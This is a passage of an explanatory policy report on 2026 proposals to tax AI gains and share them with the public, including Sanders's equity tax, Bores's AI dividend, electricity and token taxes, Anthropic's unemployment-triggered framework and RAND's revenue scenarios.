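### Compared with the television remark and the note

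In the note's chapter "The Battle Against Time", the bill with the compute tax is called the Transition Economy Act. The second bill, the Shared AI Prosperity Act, would pay households a dividend from the public claim on AI infrastructure. Neither has passed by June 2028.

| | Television remark | Bills in the Citrini note | American Prosperity Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government taxes | Incremental or windfall gains from AI | Inference compute, and the returns of AI infrastructure | Companies' value added, and the replacement of workers |
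| Which companies pay | Those with the gains | Those that run or own AI systems | Companies throughout the economy |
| Who receives the money | People hit by job losses | Displaced workers, then households generally | Displaced workers and every citizen |
| When it starts | Not stated | After the crisis has begun | At preset triggers |

The dividend fund closely resembles the second bill, so Shah kept that idea and changed the taxes. His value-added tax has one clear advantage over the compute tax. Cato Institute (2026) objects that taxes on AI's inputs raise costs at the start of production, which then build up through everything made with AI. If a software company and its customer both use AI, the final price includes the tax at both stages. With a value-added tax, each company subtracts its purchases before calculating what it owes, so the tax doesn't build up this way.

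The Compact no longer targets windfall gains. annode describes no baseline of earlier profit, no normal return, and no charge limited to the chipmakers, data centers and model companies that Invezz listed as the winners. The insurers and banks that Shah considered at risk would pay too. Depending on the details, a value-added tax may include economic rent in its base, but it taxes wages at the same rate. In the worked example, a firm whose profit doubles gets a smaller bill. The displacement tax depends on staffing, regardless of whether the company gained anything.

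The plan no longer taxes windfalls in any strict sense, which probably makes it more practical. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that today's tax system can hardly capture a true windfall and that real revenue may be years away. The Compact could raise money while OpenAI and Anthropic are still making losses. Anthropic's payroll in the third quarter of 2026 was presumably larger than its operating loss, so it would probably have owed value-added tax. But the plan loses the appeal of Shah's original remark, in which only the winners from AI paid.

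### Shah's reasons

Shah told TBPN that the problem is "very fixable", because AI will make the economy grow enormously if the government handles it properly. "The winners should win", he said, but the rest of the country should get a larger slice too. In the note's scenario, labor's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46% in four years. Output would have to grow by 22% over those years, or about 5% a year, just to keep workers' total income level. The American economy grew more slowly than that even in the strong third quarter of 2026, so Shah is counting on growth well outside normal experience. If output doubled, workers as a group would earn 64% more despite their smaller share.

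He also argues that redistribution would protect the AI industry's funding from an economic crisis. But in the Citrini Research note, the recession barely affects AI investment. Nvidia reports record revenue, TSMC's factories run at more than 95% of capacity, and the biggest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers.

These two claims conflict. If a slump cuts off AI's funding, the note's loop does have a brake. If it doesn't, AI companies lose the selfish reason Shah gives them to support redistribution. He could answer that employers would keep paying for existing models while investors stopped funding new ones. That is plausible, since OpenAI still depends on outside money, but the loop would then slow too, because it needs AI that keeps improving. A better selfish reason appears elsewhere in the note, where protesters block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's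 offices for three weeks. The public may be more tolerant of companies that share their gains.

Shah doesn't expect the AI companies to make the case themselves. He told TBPN that describing how the job losses might unfold would hurt their reputations and fundraising, and that people like him therefore have a duty to do it.

### His forecast for the two parties

On Hidden Forces, Shah predicted that both major parties would move well to the left on redistribution and remain as divided as ever on cultural questions. His reasoning, given earlier on TBPN, was that the parties differ only a little on economics and that working people will unite to demand a fix if jobs disappear very fast. In the note's gloomier scenario for 2028, the right calls the proposals Marxism and warns that a compute tax would give China the lead, while the left suspects that the big AI companies will help write the tax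 to suit themselves.

Some events in 2026 support Shah. Forward Future's *A tax system built on labor* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take stock from the biggest AI companies and pay dividends to the public. It also describes the Trump administration acquiring stakes in companies such as Intel and US Steel, and discussing a household dividend as one use of the proceeds. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen*, Saunders sees wide agreement on the dividend but a fight over who would control it.

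Sanders is weak evidence of a shift, because he wanted to tax the rich long before ChatGPT. The test is whether Republicans change their position, and so far they have shown more interest in the government owning shares than in raising taxes. Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* supports this. A government can buy part of Intel for national security without sending anyone a check. Shah's forecast also depends on rapid job losses, which haven't happened, so it is too early to call it wrong.

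### The burden on small firms

annode likes Shah's point that AI lets one person do the work of ten, and accuses him of then taxing that person out of business. A large company has tax lawyers, while a two-person firm has to work out its value added and its displacement tax in the evenings. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) makes a related complaint about the kind of tax in the note, which would discourage smaller firms from adopting AI because they have less money to absorb the cost.

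The complaint about paperwork is fair, since filing a tax return costs a small firm far more in proportion to its sales than a large one. But lawmakers can exempt small firms, and most countries with a value-added tax do so. Britain requires businesses to register for the tax only if their yearly sales exceed £90,000. Clausing (2026) proposes a higher top corporate tax rate for only about the largest 2% of American corporations. Many small American businesses don't pay corporate tax, because their owners pay income tax on the profits instead. annode compares the Compact to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but that law requires only employers with at least 50 full-time workers to provide insurance.

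An exemption should depend on sales, not the number of employees, since one founder with many AI agents might earn as much as a company with hundreds of staff. Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. The displacement tax is harder to fix. If it depends on the level of the wage share, a solo founder's business is the most heavily taxed in the country, and annode is right about that.

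### A basic income by another name

annode also says that the dividend is a universal basic income and that Shah avoids the term. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, seems to agree. In a comment on the essay he thanked Shah for including one, "even if you just described it as an AI dividend". They have a point, because an equal, unconditional payment to every citizen is a basic income in form.

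annode argues that such payments keep people alive and take away their purpose. Whether the dividend would do that depends mostly on its size. A dividend like Alaska's pays less than $2,000 a year, and hardly anyone can stop working on that. The federal poverty line for a single person is $15,960. Paying that much to all 340 million Americans would cost about $5.4 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government collects in total. longform.social gets $573 billion by counting only the 35.9 million people below the poverty line, but a payment to them alone would not be a dividend for everyone.

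The same arithmetic is a problem for Shah, because a dividend small enough to leave people's reasons for working intact can't replace an $80,000 salary or do much for consumer spending. The payments to displaced workers might discourage work more, because people could lose them when they found a job. annode would tie support to work, retraining or caring for others. That would be cheaper, but people would be retraining when nobody knows which occupations AI won't take over. Shah writes that he feels the worry about purpose himself, "as someone without meaningful personal economic worries".

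### Control of the fund

annode's last objection is about power. The government would get a source of revenue that doesn't depend on people having jobs, and whoever ran the fund would decide "who eats". Shah says the dividend would make citizens "shareholders in the transition". annode replies that a shareholder has a vote and a stake that can grow, while a citizen would have only a check that somebody else controls.

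Some of this is exaggerated. The federal government sends Social Security payments to about 70 million people, and they have not become its obedient dependents. Politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. An automatic trigger written into law takes decisions away from officials once Congress has set it, though annode counts the triggers as another tool for central planners.

Alaska's history supports annode's view of the dividend itself. In 2016 the governor vetoed roughly half of that year's payment because low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, so residents depend on what the legislature and the governor agree to each year. Unlike shareholders, residents can't sell their stake if they dislike the payout.

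## Other ways to give the public a share of AI gains

In 2026, many people besides Shah proposed ways to share the gains from AI, and there is no sign that they took the idea from him. The best-known plan, a tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares, goes back to a 2025 law journal article.

The tax Shah described on television would rise with profit. It would have collected nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when both had operating losses, and it would give employers no reason to keep workers. The other plans mostly solve the problem of companies without profits, but few do much to encourage employers to keep workers.

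| Proposal | What the government takes | When money arrives | Reaches firms without profits? | Discourages replacing workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's windfall tax | Part of the rise in profits | Once profits pass the baseline | No | No |
| Sanders's equity tax | Half the shares of large AI companies | Shares after 90 days, cash later | Yes | Not directly |
| Voluntary stakes | Shares that companies offer | When a company agrees | Yes | No |
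| Bores's AI dividend | A tax on AI use, and shares | Payments start after AI displaces workers | Yes | A little |
| Warren's and Salinas's electricity charges | A charge on data centers' power | Soon after the law takes effect | Yes | Hardly |
| Casar's token tax | A charge on AI use, linked to unemployment | Soon after the law takes effect | Yes | Yes, if the rate is high and suppliers pass it on |
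| Reform of ordinary taxes | More from profits, investors or consumption | Depends on the tax | Partly | A little, if it ends tax breaks for machines |

### Sanders's tax on shares

US Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would create an equity tax, which a company pays in its own newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, which would own half the company. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so founders couldn't protect their control by holding shares with extra votes. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) lists dividend payments and housing among the uses of the money.

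The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Because the threshold depends on sales, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe the tax despite their losses. The bill covers all three groups on Shah's list of winners, but not a bank that merely uses AI to cut staff. Its definition of a company doesn't mention nationality, but the United States would have trouble making a foreign company such as Samsung issue shares in Seoul.

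Because of the threshold, a company with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million loses half its ownership. A company couldn't avoid this by splitting in two, because the bill counts related companies together.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a covered company would have to give the government a matching share every time it issued a new one, even when it paid employees in stock. This could discourage investment more than the initial tax does. Suppose a company has 200 shares worth $1 each after paying the tax, and it needs $10 for a project. It sells 10 shares to investors and gives 10 to the government, for a total of 220. For each share to keep its value, the project must be worth at least $20, twice what it costs. A company could avoid this by borrowing or using its profits. That would be harder for AI model companies, which have little profit and raise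 much of their money by selling shares.

The bill would give companies with other lines of business 90 days to separate them from AI. The telephone company AT&T had about two years when the American government broke it up in the 1980s. The bill would also make it harder for a company to stop counting as American by moving its headquarters abroad. The company would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, instead of the 80% in existing law.

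Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the government's shares and place representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when that hurt profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

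Sanders's office estimates in its summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. That matches the arithmetic, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. The $350 billion is more than twice the $160 billion needed to replace half the pay of 4 million displaced workers. But split equally, it would give someone who had lost an $80,000 salary only $1,030.

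According to the summary, the fund "will distribute" 5% of its value, but the US Senate bill only authorizes Congress to spend that much. Congress would still have to vote for the money, and it could choose to spend it on health care or housing instead of checks. Such payments can also vary widely. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

### The argument over public ownership

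According to Coy's *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I. The Big Disagreement*, Sanders took the idea from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that an equity tax would raise money, spread wealth and give the public a say in how AI companies behave. Much of the wealth in technology is held in shares, which a tax on yearly profit misses. As legal precedent, they cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for future oyster farmers.

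The oyster-shell precedent helps, but it doesn't settle the matter, because owning part of a company can bring votes on how to run it. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that Congress has never used its taxing power to take part ownership of a company.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also say the public has earned its share, because AI companies trained their models on people's writing and data, often without consent. This is a good argument for taxing model companies, but a weaker one for taxing chipmakers or robot manufacturers, which may not have trained a model on anybody's work. Windfall Trust adds that a general fund wouldn't specifically pay the writers and artists whose work went into the models, or the workers who lost their jobs.

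Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, is sympathetic but doubts that the tax would raise much cash. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he notes that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year. Even if it paid out all of that, the fund's half would be about $130 billion, little more than a third of the promised $350 billion.

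If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year instead, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Avi-Yonah fears that such sales might eventually leave no revenue. That would not happen if share prices rose by at least 5% a year, because the remaining shares would hold their total value. The public would lose control of the companies well before the fund ran out of money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have suggested both selling shares and borrowing against them. Borrowing would let the fund keep its votes, but it would owe interest even if AI shares crashed.

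Avi-Yonah's second objection is that if a company the government half owned did serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop it. He also wants a "golden share", a special share that lets a government veto major decisions, because he thinks control matters more than revenue. His complaint that the professors' plan gives the public only limited powers applies less to the bill, because with half the votes the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders.

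In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects to that control. It warns that companies would use their government directors to win contracts or to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals. Directors who put other goals ahead of profit could also slow the development of new products. American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The fund would use different people at each company, but they would all have the same instructions. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

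The worry about competition seems justified. A fund that owns half of every big model company loses money when those companies undercut one another. A commission responsible for worker welfare might even welcome higher AI prices, since they would make replacing people less profitable. Higher prices are the only way the bill might slow layoffs, and the companies' customers would pay them.

Windfall Trust also argues that an equity tax on AI companies helps only if their shareholders end up with the gains, and competition may pass those gains to the businesses and consumers who use AI. Sanders's bill includes chipmakers and data centers, so it covers the possibility that the gains go to suppliers, but not that they go to users. Windfall Trust adds that investors may conclude that a government that has taken half of a company once could take more later. The bill's rule on future share issues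 would do little to reassure them.

### Voluntary stakes in AI companies

President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership, though not Sanders's method. Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports giving the American people a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets that may earn them an income, rather than taxing other people's income and handing out the proceeds.

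OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, before Sanders's bill. Citizens would receive the fund's returns directly, even if they had never owned shares, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Coy reports that the fund would also own shares in companies that use AI, which would spread the risk better than Sanders's fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later met Sanders and agreed in principle to some public ownership, but not to 50%. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that Trump and Altman then indicated the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement, and that OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government 5% of the company.

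If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of the stake's value annually would give every American about $7 a year. A stake of this size is therefore mostly symbolic unless many companies contribute or OpenAI becomes far more valuable.

The bigger difference between a gift and a tax is who sets the terms. Congress would decide the size of an equity tax, and every company above the threshold would owe it. With a gift, each company decides whether to give, how much, and whether to include voting rights, so some may benefit from the public goodwill their rivals earn without contributing. A later administration could also give up or renegotiate a stake that depends on a private contract.

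Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call the voluntary approach a bribe, in which companies give Trump shares and he delays regulation. They don't show that anyone has made such a deal, but a company that offers $50 billion of stock to the government that regulates it probably expects something in return, and the public might never learn what. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic or Google.

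A gift would spare Congress a fight over a 50% levy, and investors would have much less reason to flee a 5% dilution that the company itself had accepted. The Trump administration has also shown that it will own shares. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already had stakes in 20 companies by early June, though that count is contested. Unlike many of those stakes, Altman's offer would not cost the government money.

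### Payments that depend on job losses

Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026. Direct payments would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to a campaign memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

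He would fund the dividend with a "modest" tax on AI use, shares in the leading AI companies, and changes to the tax rules that now reward investment in AI that reduces work for people. The money would also pay for training and government oversight of AI. Two of the three sources could apply to companies that make losses, and the tax on use would make replacing people with AI slightly more expensive.

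Insurers can pay claims because they collect premiums beforehand. If Bores's taxes began only when the payments did, the government would have to borrow at first. Starting the taxes earlier would help, but not by much at a modest rate. Based on third-quarter revenue, a 10% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise about $11 billion a year. Three years of that tax would cover roughly a fifth of the cost of supporting 4 million displaced workers for one year.

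The trigger is also hard to define, as it is in Shah's plan, and Axios doesn't name the statistics Bores would use. A trigger based on total unemployment would be simple to run, but it would start the payments even in a recession unrelated to AI.

Anthropic uses unemployment as the main signal in the framework it published in June 2026. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company recommends different policies for three levels of disruption:

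- **About 5% unemployment:** The government would support training, wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job) and incentives for companies to keep staff. It would also let existing investment accounts, which now hold only index funds, own stakes in AI companies.
- **10% unemployment:** The priority would be larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the hardest-hit industries. The government might also pay companies to spread out job cuts.
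- **Unprecedented unemployment:** The government would need new taxes and new ways of sharing the money, which might include a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shares for the public.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this order, because it sells AI and the new taxes come only in the worst case. In the Citrini note's scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2% in a severe recession. Anthropic's scheme would then call for bigger benefits but not yet for new taxes. The actual rate in November 2026 was 4.0%.

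The case for waiting is reasonable, since a new tax would have costs and the job losses may never come. But a government that waits for unprecedented unemployment will have to design the tax during the crisis. Anthropic acknowledges that unemployment alone may not reflect all of the damage, and says governments should also watch wages, workforce participation and labor's share of income.

Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, and it has committed $350 million: $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship program. The money is useful for research, but it equals about 2% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than the framework and proposed a tax on tokens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

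### Taxes on electricity and AI use

Senator Elizabeth Warren, like Valenti, would charge a fee on the electricity that large AI data centers use, whether or not they make a profit. Gioino reports that she wants the tax to help people whom AI displaces. Wamhoff and colleagues see other benefits in such a tax, since data centers strain the power grid and can raise other customers' bills. They warn that some data centers generate their own power, which a utility's meters wouldn't record.

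Congresswoman Andrea Salinas's bill would tax electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas estimates the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year and would spend it on needs such as affordable housing, public lands and hazardous waste cleanup.

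This is tiny compared with the cost of supporting displaced workers. To raise $160 billion, the rate would have to be about 91 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what American industry typically pays for electricity. It would have to be even higher if the tax led data centers to use less. A 1-cent charge wouldn't slow layoffs either, because chips and buildings account for much of the cost of AI. An electricity tax makes more sense as a way to pay for power lines.

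Senator Ron Wyden has suggested a tax on data center operators' revenue, which could raise more because revenue is much larger than the power bill. The tax would also apply to operators that borrow heavily and have little profit left after paying interest. Wyden says helping people harmed by AI should be a priority for the money. He would also end several tax breaks for data centers.

Casar's token tax would apply closer to the decision to replace a worker. His bill links the tax rate to the national unemployment rate, and the revenue would pay for jobs in fields such as childcare, health care and construction. AI would become more expensive when jobs are scarce, and displaced people would be offered work as well as money. But unemployment caused by an oil shock would also raise the tax, even if AI had displaced nobody.

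Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed charging large companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not give an exact rate. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that a token is too hard to define. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that each AI company divides text into tokens in its own way, so the same question can produce different token counts on ChatGPT and Claude.

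AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, though, so the government wouldn't need a new measuring system. Casar's plan also limits the problem by using AI revenue as an alternative measure. But a tax on revenue would miss AI that a company runs on its own computers, including models that anyone can download.

### RAND's four scenarios and reform of ordinary taxes

Some researchers share Shah's worry that AI could shrink tax revenue even if the economy keeps growing, but think governments should repair existing taxes. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, reports that taxes on labor supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. An earlier RAND report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), puts the share from individual income and payroll taxes at 84%. That figure is higher because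 it includes the income tax individuals pay on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

RAND's brief cites an estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers affected most. Losing well-paid jobs reduces tax revenue the most, because a lawyer pays much more tax than a cashier. Shah's scenario involves less displacement, but it happens much faster.

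RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at a monopoly price or at cost. If companies charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, but Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap and widely available, the savings go into lower prices instead, and there may be little profit to tax.

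The table applies this reasoning to $320 billion of lost wages, the total for 4 million jobs at $80,000. The tax rates, 30% on wages and 15% on profits, are invented, but they have the two-to-one ratio that RAND's finding implies. The results illustrate the reasoning and are not RAND's estimates.

| | AI sold at a monopoly price | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find similar jobs | Revenue rises by $48 billion a year | Little change |
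| Displaced workers find no jobs | Revenue falls by $48 billion a year | Revenue falls by $96 billion a year |

Shah's windfall tax works only in the left-hand column. In the bottom right corner, where the government loses the most and people need the most help, competition has removed the profit he wants to tax. The top row also leaves out the transition. Price and Suresh find that the loss of revenue would resemble a recession even if displaced workers eventually found jobs with similar pay. Windfall Trust has estimated that rich countries' combined tax revenue could fall by 15% in the worst case, according to Bloomberg Government.

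Price and Suresh recommend relying less on labor taxes and more on corporate and excise taxes, and limiting profit shifting. They also want the government to plan how to support incomes and to prevent a harmful fall in prices. If a few companies make windfall profits, they suggest regulation, a special tax or even nationalization. In their plan, the broader reforms would come first, and a tax like Shah's would depend on how AI affects markets.

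The think tank ITIF (2026) considers the danger to revenue exaggerated. It estimates that labor's share of income would have to fall sharply in a year for tax revenue to decline, because the economy would still be growing. If labor's share starts at 57% and total income grows by 5%, workers' total income falls only if their share drops below 57%/1.05, or 54.3%. A fall of nearly three points in a year would be unusual. However, a government whose pension and health costs rise every year needs its revenue to grow, and its unemployment costs would rise too.

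Tax reform could also reduce the incentive to replace workers. The effective tax rate on labor in the United States is 25.5%, compared with 5% on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The comparison draws on research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who conclude that companies sometimes automate work even when a machine is hardly better at it than a person. Narrowing the gap between the two rates would discourage that kind of automation, but it wouldn't protect a job that AI can do at a hundredth of the cost.

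Researchers disagree about how much the rules for deducting equipment contribute to the gap. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who costs the same amount over ten years. The company can deduct the full price of the machine in the first year, but it deducts the employee's pay year by year. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the early deduction is worth about $20,000.

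This comparison is a little unfair, because a company deducts wages when it pays them, and a company that buys the machine outright also pays the full price in the first year. The advantage is clearer when the company borrows to buy the machine, because it gets the full deduction before it has repaid the loan and can also deduct the interest. Wamhoff and colleagues would therefore limit interest deductions too. An employer that rents AI by the month deducts the cost as it pays, just as it does with wages, so the rule mainly helps whoever owns the data center.

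Another option under discussion is to tax investors more heavily. A bill from Wyden would tax very wealthy people each year on the rise in value of their publicly traded shares, even if they hadn't sold them. This could raise money from a successful AI company's shareholders years before the company made a taxable profit. Holtz-Eakin thinks Congress will never raise taxes on capital gains, and its record partly supports his view.

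### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No government appears to have enacted a windfall tax specifically on AI by early December 2026. South Korea came closest to sharing a windfall, but it was deciding how to use extra revenue from its ordinary corporate tax. None of the main proposals in Washington appears to have become law. Leddy described four bills as newly introduced in the summer, and RAND was still presenting tax changes as future options on 18 November.

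| Proposal | Latest stage identified |
|---|---|
| Sanders's equity tax (S. 4825) | Introduced in the Senate in June |
| Senator Mark Warner's limits on tax breaks for data centers (S. 5054) | Introduced in the Senate in July |
| Casar's token tax (H.R. 10044) | Introduced in the House in August |
| Salinas's electricity tax (H.R. 10102) | Introduced in the House in August |
| Wyden's tax on data center revenue | White paper in August, with a draft bill planned for the fall |
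| Warren's electricity fee | Published proposal |
| Bores's AI dividend | Campaign plan published in April |
| Trump's and Altman's voluntary stakes | Under discussion in the summer, with no completed deal reported |
| RAND's and Anthropic's recommendations | Published advice |

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. The bills introduced in August suggest that some members had begun to, but all four will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027.
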